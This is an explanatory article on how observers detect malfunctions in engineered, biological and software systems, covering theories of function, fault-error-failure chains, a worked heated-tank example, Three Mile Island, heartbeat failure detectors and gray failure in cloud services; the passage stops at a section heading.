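# Detecting malfunctions in complex systems: how observers tell abnormal from normal behaviour

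## What malfunction means and how detection works

Malfunction detection means judging from the available measurements whether a system is doing what it is supposed to do. Engineers do this for engines and power grids, computer operators for servers, doctors for bodies, and ecologists for lakes and forests. The observer is the person, organisation or program that makes the judgement, often from ambiguous evidence. In early August 2025, users began to complain that answers from Claude, Anthropic's language model, had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that the company could not at first distinguish these complaints from the normal variation in user feedback. Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persisted, and then found three separate bugs in the infrastructure that runs the model.

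A rise in complaints is at best a sign of something unusual. To judge whether anything is wrong, the observer also needs a standard.

### Function and malfunction

A system's function is what it is supposed to do by the standard in use, though theories of function disagree about where that standard comes from. A system malfunctions when it fails to perform its function, or performs it with effects that the standard rules out.

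Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, give the two halves of that definition separate names. A device dysfunctions when it does its job less reliably or less well than one can justifiably expect of its type. Their example is a car's starter motor with a few missing teeth, which usually starts the engine but fails when the gap lines up with the flywheel. A device misfunctions when it can do its job but also produces a harmful side effect that comparable devices avoid, as with a film camera that took good pictures but grew hot enough to risk burning the user. One bad result does not establish a malfunction, since an anti-aircraft missile in perfect order can miss its target. The missile dysfunctions only if it could not have hit. An observer therefore has to infer what a device would do on suitable occasions in general from what it did on some of them.

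Floridi and colleagues treat the condition that a camera must not burn anyone as a constraint on how it performs its function of taking pictures. Including such conditions in the function would leave a single kind of malfunction, but they argue that the list of things a camera must not do (smoke, smell, interfere with other appliances) has no end. The distinction matters for detection because an observer who tests only the function will pass a camera that burns people. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, draws a similar line for automated driving. The vehicle must move into the correct lane for an upcoming turn. As a separate safety requirement, it must not cross a lane boundary if that would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A vehicle can reach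 the correct lane and break the safety requirement in the same manoeuvre.

However, not every harmful effect counts as a malfunction. Floridi and colleagues deny that petrol cars malfunction when they pollute, because burning petrol unavoidably pollutes, whereas an oven can cook without scorching the floor beneath it. They allow that the verdict on cars may change once clean vehicles are widely available at a similar cost. The same car would then count as malfunctioning without having changed, because it is judged against a standard rather than its own past behaviour.

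Software makes the definition harder to apply because every copy of a program contains the same instructions. Floridi and colleagues conclude that software cannot dysfunction at all. If a program does not do what its makers intended, they argue, the design was wrong, and the copy may be working correctly for the design it has. De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, object that this kind of argument assumes engineers still control the machine's behaviour to a degree that they no longer do. Programs have become too complex for any technique to locate every fault reliably, and many other parties help build and run them, so performance can suffer without broken hardware or a design error. Much of this dispute is about who is responsible. An observer who wants to know whether a service meets its standard can leave the dispute unresolved and count a design error as a source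 of malfunction like any other.

### Fault, error and failure

A malfunction usually starts before anyone notices it. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) describes a chain of fault, error and failure. A fault is the underlying defect. When it becomes active, it produces an error, which is a wrong state inside the system. If the error spreads until it reaches the users, the service they receive is no longer correct, and this is called a failure.

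A fault can be present long before it causes an error or a failure, as an aircraft software bug illustrates. *A Roadmap Towards Resilient Internet of Things for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ratasich, Khalid and colleagues, 2018) cites a 2015 news report that a bug in the Boeing 787 could make the power control units shut down the generators after 248 days of uninterrupted power. The likely cause is a counter overflow, since a signed 32-bit counter of hundredths of a second overflows after 2³¹ / 8,640,000 ≈ 248.6 days. If so, the fault is a counter too small for its task, which is present from delivery but dormant until the overflow. The error is the nonsensical count that appears in the ninth month, and the failure is the loss of electrical power.

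Many errors never cause a failure. A program may overwrite the wrong value before anything uses it, or a spare component may take over. Monitoring the service catches failures, but only after they have reached users. Monitoring internal states can catch an error sooner, but it also raises alarms about errors that would not have caused a failure. Some faults are also hard to observe a second time. Avižienis and colleagues describe most of the design faults that remain in large, complex software as elusive, meaning that they become active only under rare combinations of internal state and outside requests, which engineers struggle to reproduce.

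The chain also repeats at every scale. A pump that has stopped working is a failure to the engineer who maintains pumps and a fault to the operator of the cooling system that contains it. The observer has to decide where the system's boundary lies before using any of these terms.

Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against a system's function rather than its specification, which is the written statement of what the system must do, under which conditions and within which tolerance. A service can meet its specification and still fail its users. The fault then lies in the specification, and people may recognise the failure only afterwards, from its consequences. They therefore write that failures can be "subjective and disputable". *Failure (glossary)* in SEBoK, an online guide to systems engineering, includes a definition that avoids this dispute by saying that a failure occurs when any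 part of an item does not perform as its specification requires. This definition is easier to apply, but it would not count an oven burning the floor as a failure unless the specification ruled that out.

Engineering standards use the same words in different senses, and sometimes in a different order. In Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, a fault results from a failure or from a deficiency at an earlier stage, such as design or manufacture (*fault*, 2015). Its entry for *failure* (2020) excludes items that consist only of software. Khlaaf notes the inconsistency and follows a joint software standard in which the error comes first and appears as a fault. Control engineers have their own glossary, *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC).

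| Source | Fault | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Avižienis and colleagues | The cause of an error | The event in which service departs from correct service |
| Electropedia | Inability to perform as required, due to an internal state | Loss of the ability to perform as required |
| Khlaaf | Manifestation of an error in a software system | End of the ability to perform a required function, or inability to perform within set limits |
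| IFAC | Unpermitted deviation of a property from the acceptable, usual or standard condition | Permanent interruption of the system's ability |

IFAC's definition of a fault puts "acceptable" and "usual" side by side as if either would do. They can come apart.

### Unusual and wrong

An anomaly is an observation that is improbable or out of pattern. Observers identify anomalies by comparing observations with each other, and malfunctions by comparing them with a standard. A system's behaviour can be anomalous without being a malfunction, a malfunction without being anomalous, both, or neither.

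| | Working | Malfunctioning |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | A wiper clears the windscreen, as most wipers do | Every oven of one model scorches the floor |
| Unusual | A sound gauge gives a reading far from its average | A starter motor with missing teeth fails where others of its type start the car |

A working gauge gives occasional stray readings. If its readings follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), about 0.27% of them lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, where the standard deviation measures their typical scatter. A gauge that reports once a minute gives 1,440 readings a day, so an observer who treats every such outlier as a malfunction will raise about four false alarms a day even when the gauge works perfectly.

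A fault is harder to detect when every unit has it, because comparing the units reveals no difference. Floridi and colleagues describe a gas range that lacked an adequate heat shield beneath the oven. It cooked food properly but tended to scorch the floor in ordinary use. If every unit does this, an observer can recognise the fault by comparing the range with other designs, which cook without burning the floor. They give a similar warning about a cheap dart gun, which works properly if it hits its target as often as other guns of its type, unless those guns are broken too.

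The Boeing bug is harder still. The fault was in the design, yet on day 100 comparing aircraft or checking their electrical supply would have revealed nothing wrong. Running identical copies of a system and comparing their results has the same limit. According to Avižienis and colleagues, identical copies are adequate when hardware parts fail independently, but tolerating a design fault that recurs reliably requires versions that separate teams have designed and built differently.

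### Detection in five steps

A small example is enough to show the whole procedure. A tank of water has a heater and one thermometer. Let x be the temperature of the water above ambient, that is, above the temperature of its surroundings, and let u be the heater input, expressed as the number of degrees that the heater adds in one time step. In a healthy tank

x(next) = 0.9x + u.

The water loses a tenth of its excess warmth to the room at each step. With a constant input u, its temperature above ambient, x, settles where gain and loss balance, so x = 0.9x + u, which gives x = 10u. An input of 2 holds the tank at 20 degrees above ambient.

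Suppose the heater loses half its power while its setting stays at 2. It now adds 1 degree per step instead of 2, so the water cools from 20 to 19, then to 18.1, then to 17.29, and eventually settles at 10. For now, this example ignores scatter in the thermometer readings.

1. State the standard. Say the water must stay between 18 and 22 degrees above ambient. The weak heater is then the fault, the slide through 19 and 18.1 is the error, and the failure comes at the third step, at 17.29. The mistake to fear here is a faulty specification. A band on temperature leaves out leaks, for instance. A standard can also be needlessly strict: Avižienis and colleagues cite AAS, an abandoned replacement for the American air traffic control system, whose limit on complete outages began at 3 seconds a year and became 5 minutes a year in a new contract of 1994.

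2. Choose measurements. The thermometer gives no direct reading of the heater's power, and from a single reading of 19 the observer cannot tell a tank that has cooled by a degree from a thermometer that reads a degree low. A fault that alters none of the chosen measurements stays invisible, however careful the remaining steps are.

3. Build a reference, a description of normal behaviour with which to compare the readings. For the tank this is the equation. An observer who does not know the equation can estimate one from past records, but the records may come from a tank that was already faulty, or from conditions that no longer hold. In a draughtier room the water would keep less than nine tenths of its warmth, and a sound tank would look broken.

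4. Compute a discrepancy. The residual is the measured value minus the value that the reference predicted. Starting from 20, the reference predicts 20 again; the thermometer reads 19, so the residual is −1. The next prediction starts from the new reading: 0.9 × 19 + 2 = 19.1, against a measured 18.1, and the residual is again −1. It stays at −1 at every step, even as the water gets colder and colder. The error at this step is to process the discrepancy in a way that hides the fault. An average over the last ten residuals would stand at only −0.1 after the first faulty reading.

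5. Decide. The observer sets a threshold and raises an alarm when the size of the residual, ignoring its sign, exceeds it. With a threshold of 0.5 the alarm comes at the first faulty reading, two steps before the tank leaves its permitted band. With the same threshold on the ten-step average it comes at the sixth reading, three steps too late. With a threshold of 1.5 on the plain residual it never comes at all, and the tank settles 8 degrees below its permitted minimum in silence. Avižienis and colleagues call this outcome an unsignaled failure. Its opposite is the false alarm, and a low threshold invites it, because the readings of a real thermometer scatter even when the tank is healthy.

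A mistake in an early step can make all the later ones fail. Suppose the heater had been running at half power since records began. An equation estimated from those records would be x(next) = 0.9x + 0.5u, which predicts the cold tank's temperature exactly. The residual would be zero, so no threshold, however low, would produce an alarm. The first alarm would come when somebody repaired the heater, because the water would then warm by 1 degree more per step than the reference predicted.

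## Deciding what the system is supposed to do

The tank example started with the assumption that the water must stay between 18 and 22 degrees above ambient. For a real tank, somebody has to choose that range. Yet doctors readily call some hearts defective, even though nobody chose a standard for the heart. Philosophers have looked for the source of such standards in three places: the intentions of the people who make or use a thing, the history of selection that produced it, and its present role in a larger system.

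The heart is the usual test case for accounts of function, because it pumps blood and also makes a noise. An acceptable account should count pumping as the heart's function, but not making a noise. It should also count pumping as the function of a heart that cannot pump, because otherwise a doctor could not call the failure a malfunction.

### Intention

The natural way to decide what an artefact is supposed to do is to ask what its designer intended. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, gives the example of a sundial's gnomon, the part that casts the shadow, which is there because somebody believed that its shadow would show the time. He then imagines a stone that fell onto a mosaic when a building collapsed, and that local people have used for centuries to tell the time. Nobody designed this sundial, but Cummins accepts that standard use may give a thing a function.

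Toyoshima and Jansen (2025), in *Malfunctioning Artifacts*, distinguish an artefact's design function, which its maker gives it, from its use function, which is what people use it for, such as opening a paint can with a screwdriver. A screwdriver with a worn tip may still open paint cans well, so whether it is broken depends on whether the maker's purpose or the user's counts. Floridi and colleagues count only functions that the designer intended or that common usage sanctions, so on their account a telephone that holds a door open badly is not a malfunctioning doorstop.

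Even when the function is clear, a failure to perform it is not always a malfunction. Toyoshima and Jansen quote the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker, who defines a malfunction as an artefact's failure when a competent operator tries to use it for its intended function under the conditions its designers planned for. The function must also be physically possible. This definition excludes a car stalled by a learner and an amulet that fails to ward off evil spirits.

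This account works well for an artificial heart. Its makers intended it to pump, not to hum, and a jammed valve does not change that intention. A natural heart has no maker, unless one believes a god designed it. Appealing to standard use does not solve the problem, because doctors routinely listen to heart sounds to find disease. If standard use can confer a function, then making those sounds is also a function of the heart.

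### Selection

On a selection account, a thing's function is whatever its predecessors did that explains why things of its kind exist now. Larry Wright, Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed versions of this idea. Hearts exist today because animals whose hearts pumped blood left more descendants. The sound of the heartbeat did not contribute to this, so it is a by-product. A heart that cannot pump counts as malfunctioning because its function depends on its ancestry, not its present condition, so it is still supposed to pump.

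Cummins objects to explaining why hearts exist by what they do. An artificial pump would also circulate the blood, so circulation alone cannot explain why an animal has a heart rather than something else that does the same job. A heart's present pumping also cannot have caused it to be there. Selection theorists can answer that the cause is what earlier hearts did. But to use this answer, an observer needs to know the history, and nobody has records of what prehistoric hearts contributed.

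Selection theorists also disagree about what selection picks out. Justin Garson treats functions as activities, while Hundertmark and van den Bos argue in *Biological functions and dysfunctions* (2024) that they are dispositions, or tendencies to do something in suitable circumstances. On their view, a trait is dysfunctional when it lacks the dispositions for which selection favoured it. They argue that this covers dysfunctions due to the environment as well as internal defects, and explains why dysfunction comes in degrees. This matters to an observer because most failing hearts still pump to some extent.

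### Causal role

Cummins's own proposal leaves history out. What a part does, he argues, explains how the system that contains it behaves, and does not explain why the part is there. Conley (2023), in *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction*, sets out his definition formally. In slightly simplified form:

x has the function of doing F in a system S, relative to an analysis of S's capacity to do G, if x is capable of doing F in S, and the analysis correctly explains S's capacity to do G partly by x's capacity to do F.

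On Cummins's definition, the heart's function in the circulatory system is pumping, because pumping is part of the standard physiological explanation of how that system carries oxygen and waste around the body. The noise the heart makes is not part of that explanation, but it would be part of an explanation of how the chest produces a regular thud. Relative to that capacity, the heart would have the function of making the noise. Critics find this far too permissive. Millikan pointed out that rain helps crops grow, so the definition would give rain clouds the function of watering crops.

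The heart that cannot pump raises a different problem. The definition requires that x be capable of doing F, so this heart does not have the function of pumping and cannot fail to perform it. According to Conley, nearly everyone in the debate, including Cummins, has accepted this conclusion. Some defenders of causal roles replied that calling the heart dysfunctional only means that it lacks a capacity we care about.

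### Davies's argument that selection accounts fail too

Selection theorists long claimed that only their accounts could explain malfunction. Sullivan-Bissett (2017), in *Malfunction Defended*, quotes Millikan's remark that accounts based on present dispositions have "a crippling defect" because they cannot explain it. In 2000 Paul Sheldon Davies argued that selection accounts cannot explain it either. His argument, applied to the heart, runs as follows.

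1. On a selection account, a heart has the function of pumping because past hearts pumped, their pumping gave their owners an advantage, and that advantage explains why there are hearts today.
2. The past hearts that gave this advantage could all pump. When the account speaks of past hearts, it therefore means hearts with the capacity to pump.
3. The word "heart" must keep this meaning when the account turns to the present. Otherwise it uses one word for two kinds of thing.
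4. So a heart today belongs to the functional kind, the class of things whose function is to pump, only if it has the capacity to pump.
5. A heart that cannot pump is not a member. The norm for members does not apply to it, and it cannot malfunction.

Davies argues against rejecting the second premise by letting "heart" cover every variant, successful or not, because the account would then assign functions to the wrong things. In nineteenth-century Manchester, for example, soot blackened the trees, birds ate the pale peppered moths that stood out against the bark, and dark moths came to make up about 99% of the population. If the functional kind were wing colour in general, pale wings would also have the function of hiding moths on sooty trunks, and every healthy pale moth would seem to have malfunctioning wings.

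Sullivan-Bissett first replies that the argument covers less than Davies thinks. Selection requires that hearts had the capacity to pump, but it does not follow that a heart must keep that capacity to remain a heart. A heart that pumped for sixty years and then stopped did have the capacity that selection requires. Davies needs the further claim that it stops being a heart when it loses that capacity, and Sullivan-Bissett finds no argument for this claim.

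Sullivan-Bissett proposes a wider category to cover items, such as hearts, that were defective from the start. An item belongs if it has one of a set of structural properties and descends in the right way from an item that also had one of them, could perform the function, and was selected for performing it. A defective item can meet the structural condition, which doesn't require the ability to perform the function. Ancestry alone would not be enough, because a person's lungs also descend from people with hearts.

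Deciding which structures belong in the set is difficult. Sullivan-Bissett suggests including those that result from gene activity close enough to the activity that built working hearts. In Holt-Oram syndrome, which affects about one person in 100,000, mutations in a single gene, TBX5, often leave a hole in the wall between the two sides of the heart. Almost everything else in the heart's development is normal, so the result is still a heart, though a malfunctioning one. If development produces only a shapeless lump of tissue, the lump is not a heart and has no function that it could fail to perform.

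She shows that Davies's conclusion does not follow, but her reply relies on "close enough", which she admits is vague. She argues that any account of biological function will have borderline cases. The example is an easy one, since a heart with Holt-Oram syndrome still pumps, only less well. A heart that never pumped would have to count as a heart on its structure alone, and people could reasonably disagree about how much structure is enough. Sullivan-Bissett notes that Millikan later came to think that true malfunction is rare and that things usually fail because their surroundings differ from those in which their ancestors succeeded. An observer who accepts this should check the surroundings before concluding that the part is faulty.

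### Can a causal-role account allow malfunction?

Conley's defence of causal roles starts from the point that "capable" means little until one specifies the conditions. He imagines a rocket with an empty fuel tank. An engineer who is asked whether it is capable of launching says yes, since one need only fill the tank and press the button. When a villain runs for the button, the supervisor is relieved that the rocket is incapable of launching. Both are right, because the engineer assumes that the tank can be filled first, while the supervisor assumes that it stays empty.

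A failing heart is in the same position. Let N stand for normal circumstances and C for the condition that the heart muscle is strong enough for the blood pressure it works against. Then

- a healthy heart pumps efficiently given N;
- a failing heart pumps efficiently given N and C.

Medication or surgery may bring C about. The failing heart therefore does have a capacity to pump efficiently, and it satisfies Cummins's definition. It is dysfunctional because it needs more conditions to pump efficiently than a normal heart does. This defect matters because the whole circulation needs the same extra condition. A body whose heart needs medication to pump efficiently also needs that medication to move oxygen efficiently. Conley adds that the repair need not be possible in practice, so an incurable heart can also count as dysfunctional.

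This removes the contradiction but does not settle which circumstances are normal, a question Conley deliberately leaves open. Possible standards include statistical typicality (as in Christopher Boorse's account of health), selection history, the designer's intentions and the attitudes of the people concerned. A stomach that stops digesting during hard exercise is healthy, while one that stops because of poison is not. Conley gets this result by including the absence of hard exercise among the normal conditions for digestion, but the causal analysis of digestion is also consistent with drawing the line elsewhere.

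He also notes that one could extend Cummins's definition to require a history of design or selection. The history would then determine which contributions count as functions, and the causal analysis would show how a defect in a part affects the whole. This combination seems the most useful for detection. An engineer can work out by causal analysis alone that a weak heater leaves a tank cold, but needs some other source to know that a cold tank is bad.

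### When every copy has the same defect

Floridi and colleagues judge dysfunction in artefacts by comparing an item with others of its type. A dysfunctional item may be less reliable (it works less often) or less effective, like an old windscreen wiper that always moves but leaves streaks. A whole type can misfunction, which means that it has harmful and avoidable side effects. If every camera of one model overheats, the model misfunctions, and the maker should recall it rather than repair it. When a single item misfunctions, one of its parts is usually dysfunctional, as when a water heater leaks carbon monoxide because a seal has failed.

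A type cannot dysfunction in this sense, because there is nothing of the same type for it to fall short of. If no camera of a certain model took pictures, Floridi and colleagues would say that its makers had designed it badly. They argue that the same is true of all software. Suppose a programmer means to multiply two numbers, x*y, but writes x+y. Every copy of the program then adds equally reliably. Judged by its code, each copy works perfectly, and the programmer made the mistake. If a scratched disc corrupts an instruction, the fault is in the disc. If a compiler, the program that translates source code for the machine, makes an error, the fault is in the compiler, and is again one of design.

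Floridi and colleagues do allow software to misfunction in a limited sense. In 2008 an update to the online game EVE Online used the name of a file, boot.ini, that the operating system needed to start, and several thousand computers would not start. Every copy of the update had the problem, so an observer has to compare the program with a different program that does the same job without the harm, as with the oven that scorched floors. If no such program exists, Floridi and colleagues say, the observer can compare it with a possible program that meets the same requirements.

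There seems to be no good reason to allow this step only for side effects. The program that adds would look defective in the same way when compared with a possible program that multiplies. Floridi and colleagues even concede that a camera model that takes no pictures could count as dysfunctional when compared with cameras in general. Whether software can dysfunction therefore depends largely on how broadly one defines its type.

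De Haas and Houkes attack the argument at a different point. They find that it rests on two assumptions: that software is a self-contained unit ("self-containedness"), and that the engineer completely controls the machine's behaviour through that unit ("complete control"). If both assumptions held, any disappointing behaviour on sound hardware would have to be a design error. De Haas and Houkes use their points about complexity and shared production to challenge these assumptions.

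The complexity of software seems to be the weaker of these objections. A fault that no technique could have found is still a fault in the design, even if it would be unfair to blame the engineer for it. The objection from shared production is stronger. Suppose a payroll program finishes on time every night until the hosting company moves another customer's work onto the same machine. No hardware has broken and the payroll code does what its programmers intended, but the wages arrive late. According to de Haas's summary of the paper, there is generally no single clear answer to what failed, why, or who could have foreseen it. It is much easier to establish that the wages were late, provided somebody has written down when they are due.

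### What a specification has to state

A specification turns a standard into something an observer can check. Programmers need at least an informal one because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* points out, nobody can construct a correct program without reasoning about what it is meant to do. A specification used to detect malfunctions has to state the task, the operating conditions, the tolerance, the time span, and who sets it.

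The task includes the effects that the system must not have. No list of these can be complete, as the camera example showed, but listing the likely and serious ones is much better than listing none.

Operating conditions are easy to overlook. Floridi and colleagues use a short program that calculates the factorial of an integer, which is the product of all whole numbers from 1 up to it. The program returns 1 for an input of 0. For any other input n, it runs itself again to find the factorial of n − 1, then multiplies the result by n. An input of 3 gives 3 × 2 × 1 × 1 = 6. With an input of −1, the program moves on to −2, then −3, and so on, and never reaches 0. The stated task, "to obtain the factorial of an integer", seems to cover negative integers, although they have no factorial. Whether the program is malfunctioning depends on whether it was meant to take only non-negative integers, a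 condition that nobody wrote down.

Conditions also determine when an observer can expect to see signs of a malfunction. Toyoshima and Jansen describe Jansen's earlier distinction between having a malfunction and malfunctioning. A car with a fuel-soaked ignition plug has a malfunction while it sits in the garage overnight, because it would not start if somebody tried, but it is malfunctioning only when somebody does try. A car chained to a concrete block has no malfunction, since nobody built it to drive off in that situation.

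Tolerance says how far performance may fall short of the ideal, and the time span says when the requirement applies. The heated tank needs both. If it starts at room temperature with the heater set to 2, its temperature above ambient after n steps is

x = 20(1 − 0.9ⁿ).

This is 17.8 degrees after 21 steps and 18.03 degrees after 22. If the specification applied from when the tank was switched on, every properly working tank would count as faulty for its first 21 steps.

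Suppose a laboratory keeps samples in the tank. Its specification might look like this:

| Item | Specification for the heated tank |
|---|---|
| Task | Keep the water at 20 degrees above ambient, without leaking |
| Operating conditions | Tank full, lid on, heater set to 2, no draught |
| Tolerance | 2 degrees either way |
| Time span | From step 22 after a cold start until the next yearly service |
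| Set by | The laboratory that owns the samples |

The last row affects all the others. In a draughty room the water might keep only 85% of its excess warmth at each step and so settle at 2 / 0.15 ≈ 13.3 degrees above ambient. Under this specification the tank has not malfunctioned, because the draught breaks an operating condition, though the samples are just as cold. A manufacturer would want to keep that condition. The laboratory might prefer to remove it and require a tank that copes with draughts, in which case the same tank in the same room would have malfunctioned.

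Even with every row filled in, the specification leaves some cases undecided. Suppose nobody stirs the water and it settles into layers. It is 20 degrees above ambient near the top, where the thermometer hangs, but only 16 at the bottom, where the samples stand. The task is to keep "the water" at 20 degrees, which could mean the water at the thermometer, the average, or every part of the tank. If the laboratory decides that it means the water around the samples, the tank has failed, and its only thermometer is in the wrong place to detect the failure.

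## Choosing measurements that can reveal a fault

A second thermometer at the bottom of the unstirred tank would show at once that the samples are too cold. The one near the surface cannot, because it would read the same in a well-stirred tank.

### Detectability

An observer can detect a fault only if it changes a measurement in a way that ordinary disturbances do not. If only one thermometer measures the water's temperature, the observer cannot tell whether the thermometer is reading a degree low or the water is a degree cooler.

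Two thermometers side by side can distinguish a faulty thermometer from cooling water. If the water cools by c degrees, the changes in the two readings are (−c, −c). If only the first thermometer reads a degree low, they are (−1, 0). No value of c gives (−1, 0), so the fault is now detectable. The same test works for any number of measurements, as long as the effects add up. Each fault and each disturbance has a list of changes, one per measurement, and a fault is detectable if no combination of disturbances reproduces its list. Real readings also scatter, so the part of the fault's effect that disturbances cannot reproduce has to be large enough to stand out from the scatter.

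Adding instruments does not help detect a defect that they all share. If a factory error makes both thermometers read one degree low, the deviations are (−1, −1), the same as if the temperature had fallen by one degree.

### Faults hidden by feedback and redundancy

Now suppose a thermostat holds the water in the tank at 50 degrees above ambient. A healthy tank loses a tenth of its excess warmth at each step, so the heater has to add 0.1 × 50 = 5 degrees per step. If the insulation worsens and the tank keeps only 0.8 of its excess warmth instead of 0.9, the next reading is 0.8 × 50 + 5 = 45. The thermostat then turns the heater up until the water is back at 50, and keeping it there now takes 0.2 × 50 = 10 degrees per step. From then on the temperature looks normal, although the heater is adding twice as much heat as before, so an observer who records only the temperature can detect the fault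 only from the brief dip.

An observer can detect the fault by recording both the heater input and the temperature. The input alone is not enough, because a healthy tank held at 100 degrees would also need an input of 10. A draught that cuts the retained share to 0.85 raises the input to 7.5. If such draughts are common, the observer has to accept inputs up to 7.5 as normal, and will miss worsened insulation that cuts the retained share to 0.87 and raises the input to 6.5. Measuring the flow of air over the tank would let the observer distinguish draughts from worsened insulation.

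Feedback also makes the fault take longer to show in the temperature, the quantity the laboratory cares about. If the heater can add at most 12 degrees per step, it can hold the water at 50 degrees until the retained share falls below 0.76. At 0.75, even with the heater at its maximum, the water settles at 12 / 0.25 = 48 degrees.

Hornung, Urbanek and colleagues explain in *Model-free robot anomaly detection* (2014) that when a gear slips in a robot arm, the only effect may be that the controller sends more current to the motor, so the arm still reaches its target. A monitor that models only the positions of the joints and the hand will miss the slip until it causes further damage. Separate limits on each sensor are not much better, because the normal range of a reading depends on the arm's position, and a limit wide enough to avoid frequent false alarms misses many faults. Hornung and colleagues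 therefore monitor torques, currents, temperatures and loads together.

Redundancy can also hide a fault. Suppose three computers calculate the same result and the system uses the majority's answer. When one computer starts to give wrong answers, the output stays correct, so an observer who watches only the output will not know that the system can no longer survive another fault. Logging every disagreement between the computers would reveal the faulty one. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017), a paper on Microsoft's cloud service Azure, warns that if a system masks faults without detecting them, nobody replaces the failed components, and eventually there are too many for the system to tolerate.

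### The lamp at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system. It should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open. A lamp in the control room showed whether the control system was sending current to hold the valve open, not whether the valve was open. When the control system cut the current, the lamp went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours before somebody shut a second valve in the same line, and about half of the reactor core melted.

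The lamp was dark whether the valve had closed or stuck open, because the command was the same in both cases. Other instruments did react to the leak. The pipe beyond the valve was hot, but the operators were used to high readings there because a valve had been leaking before the accident. They also judged how much water the whole system held by the water level in one vessel, the pressurizer. That level rose as steam formed elsewhere, even though the reactor was losing water, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. After the accident, the American regulator required plants to give operators a direct indication of the position of such valves.

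### Crashed machines and slow ones

In a distributed system, computers work together by sending each other messages, and each can monitor the others only through the messages it receives. They usually do this with heartbeats, short messages that every computer sends at regular intervals. If no heartbeat arrives within a set time, called the timeout, the observer suspects that the computer has crashed.

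Suppose a machine sends a heartbeat every second and the network delivers every heartbeat within 2 seconds. Consecutive heartbeats then arrive at most 3 seconds apart, so a longer silence proves that the machine has stopped. If delays have no upper limit, no length of silence can prove this, because heartbeats may still be on their way. The observer may have received exactly the same messages from a crashed machine as from a running one, so any rule that detects the crash would also give a false alarm for the running machine.

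Tushar Chandra and Sam Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), accepted that detectors would make mistakes and defined two properties for judging them. Completeness means that the detector eventually suspects every machine that crashes, and goes on suspecting it. Accuracy limits mistakes about machines that are still running, and its strictest form requires that the detector never suspect a machine before it crashes. A useful detector needs both properties, because it could be complete simply by always suspecting every machine, or accurate by never suspecting any.

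Chandra and Toueg also defined weaker forms of accuracy that allow temporary mistakes. One requires only that the detector eventually stop suspecting any running machine. A detector can achieve this by lengthening its timeout after each mistake, provided that delays eventually stay below some limit, even an unknown one. Suppose the timeout starts at 3 seconds and doubles whenever a heartbeat arrives from a suspected machine. If the gaps between heartbeats never exceed 20 seconds, the timeout can grow to 6, then 12, then 24 seconds, so the detector makes at most three mistakes about that machine. However, a real crash may then go unnoticed for 24 seconds instead of 3. Chandra and Toueg proved that an even weaker form of accuracy is enough for a group of machines to agree on a decision, as long as a majority of them keep running.

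This theory assumes that a machine either works or stops, but a faulty component may also keep sending wrong outputs. In the worst case, it sends different ones to different observers. Ratasich and colleagues call a component fail-stop if it halts when something goes wrong, and fail-silent if it suppresses its wrong outputs.

### Gray failure

A heartbeat shows only that the part of the machine that sends heartbeats is working. Huang and colleagues give the example of a server whose request-handling module is stuck while its heartbeat module runs normally. The monitor counts the server as healthy even though users get no answer. They call this gray failure, which they define as a case where at least one user of the system, either a person or another program, observes a problem that the system's own monitor does not.

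| | No user observes a problem | At least one user observes a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor observes no problem | Healthy system, or a minor fault without visible effects | Gray failure |
| Monitor observes a problem | Early warning, or a false alarm | Failure that everyone can see, such as a crash |

A single fault can occupy different parts of this table over time. A program with a memory leak fails to release memory it has finished using. At first it has memory to spare. Then it slows down for its users while the monitor still reports it as healthy. Finally it crashes, and the monitor detects the crash.

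In several Azure incidents, virtual machines (simulated computers that share a physical one) lost most of their network connection, for instance because of a driver bug. The monitor still received their heartbeats through a program on the physical machine that could reach them without using the faulty connection, so the problem got no response until a user complained. The monitor needed measurements from counters inside the virtual machine, which in one such incident showed network traffic dropping soon after Azure had moved the machine to another host.

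Gray failure can also turn redundancy into a disadvantage. A data centre has several core switches to carry messages between its servers, and if one crashes, the network sends messages through the others. If a switch merely drops some messages at random, the network usually goes on using it. Suppose that a request involves m messages and that each passes through one of n switches at random. The probability that the request uses a particular switch is

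1 − ((n − 1) / n)ᵐ.

When one of 16 switches is bad and a request sends 100 messages, each through a randomly chosen switch, the chance that at least one message passes through the bad switch is 99.8%, so one bad switch can delay nearly every request. If each switch independently has a 1% chance of being bad, the chance of at least one bad switch is 3.9% with 4 switches and 14.9% with 16. Adding switches protects against crashes but makes this kind of delay more common.

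Automatic repair can make a failure worse when it relies on the wrong measurement. In one Azure incident, a storage server was running out of space, but because of a bug in resource reporting, the storage manager didn't detect this and kept sending it data. The server crashed, restarted, received more data and crashed again. Eventually a detector classified it as beyond repair and took it out of service. That left less space on the remaining servers, which began to fail in the same way.

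Huang and colleagues recommend both measuring more than heartbeats and sending test messages that imitate what users do, though too many test messages can overload a system that is already performing poorly. They also suggest pooling reports from many machines. If one server loses messages, any switch along the route could be responsible, but reports from thousands of servers may point to one switch. In a later talk, Huang presented Panorama, which analyses a system's code to turn its ordinary components into observers of the components they interact with.

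The 2017 paper attributes most cloud incidents to gray failure, based on the team's own experience. Li and Huang (2024), in a talk also titled *Gray Failure*, still attribute the major breakdowns in cloud services to subtle faults of this kind. *Fail-slow at Scale* (2018) collected 101 reports of a similar problem in hardware, which kept working but far below its expected speed. Some processors, for example, ran at half speed for lack of power. Engineers and operators wrote these reports about incidents they remembered, so the collection shows that such faults occur but not how often.

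### Silent data corruption

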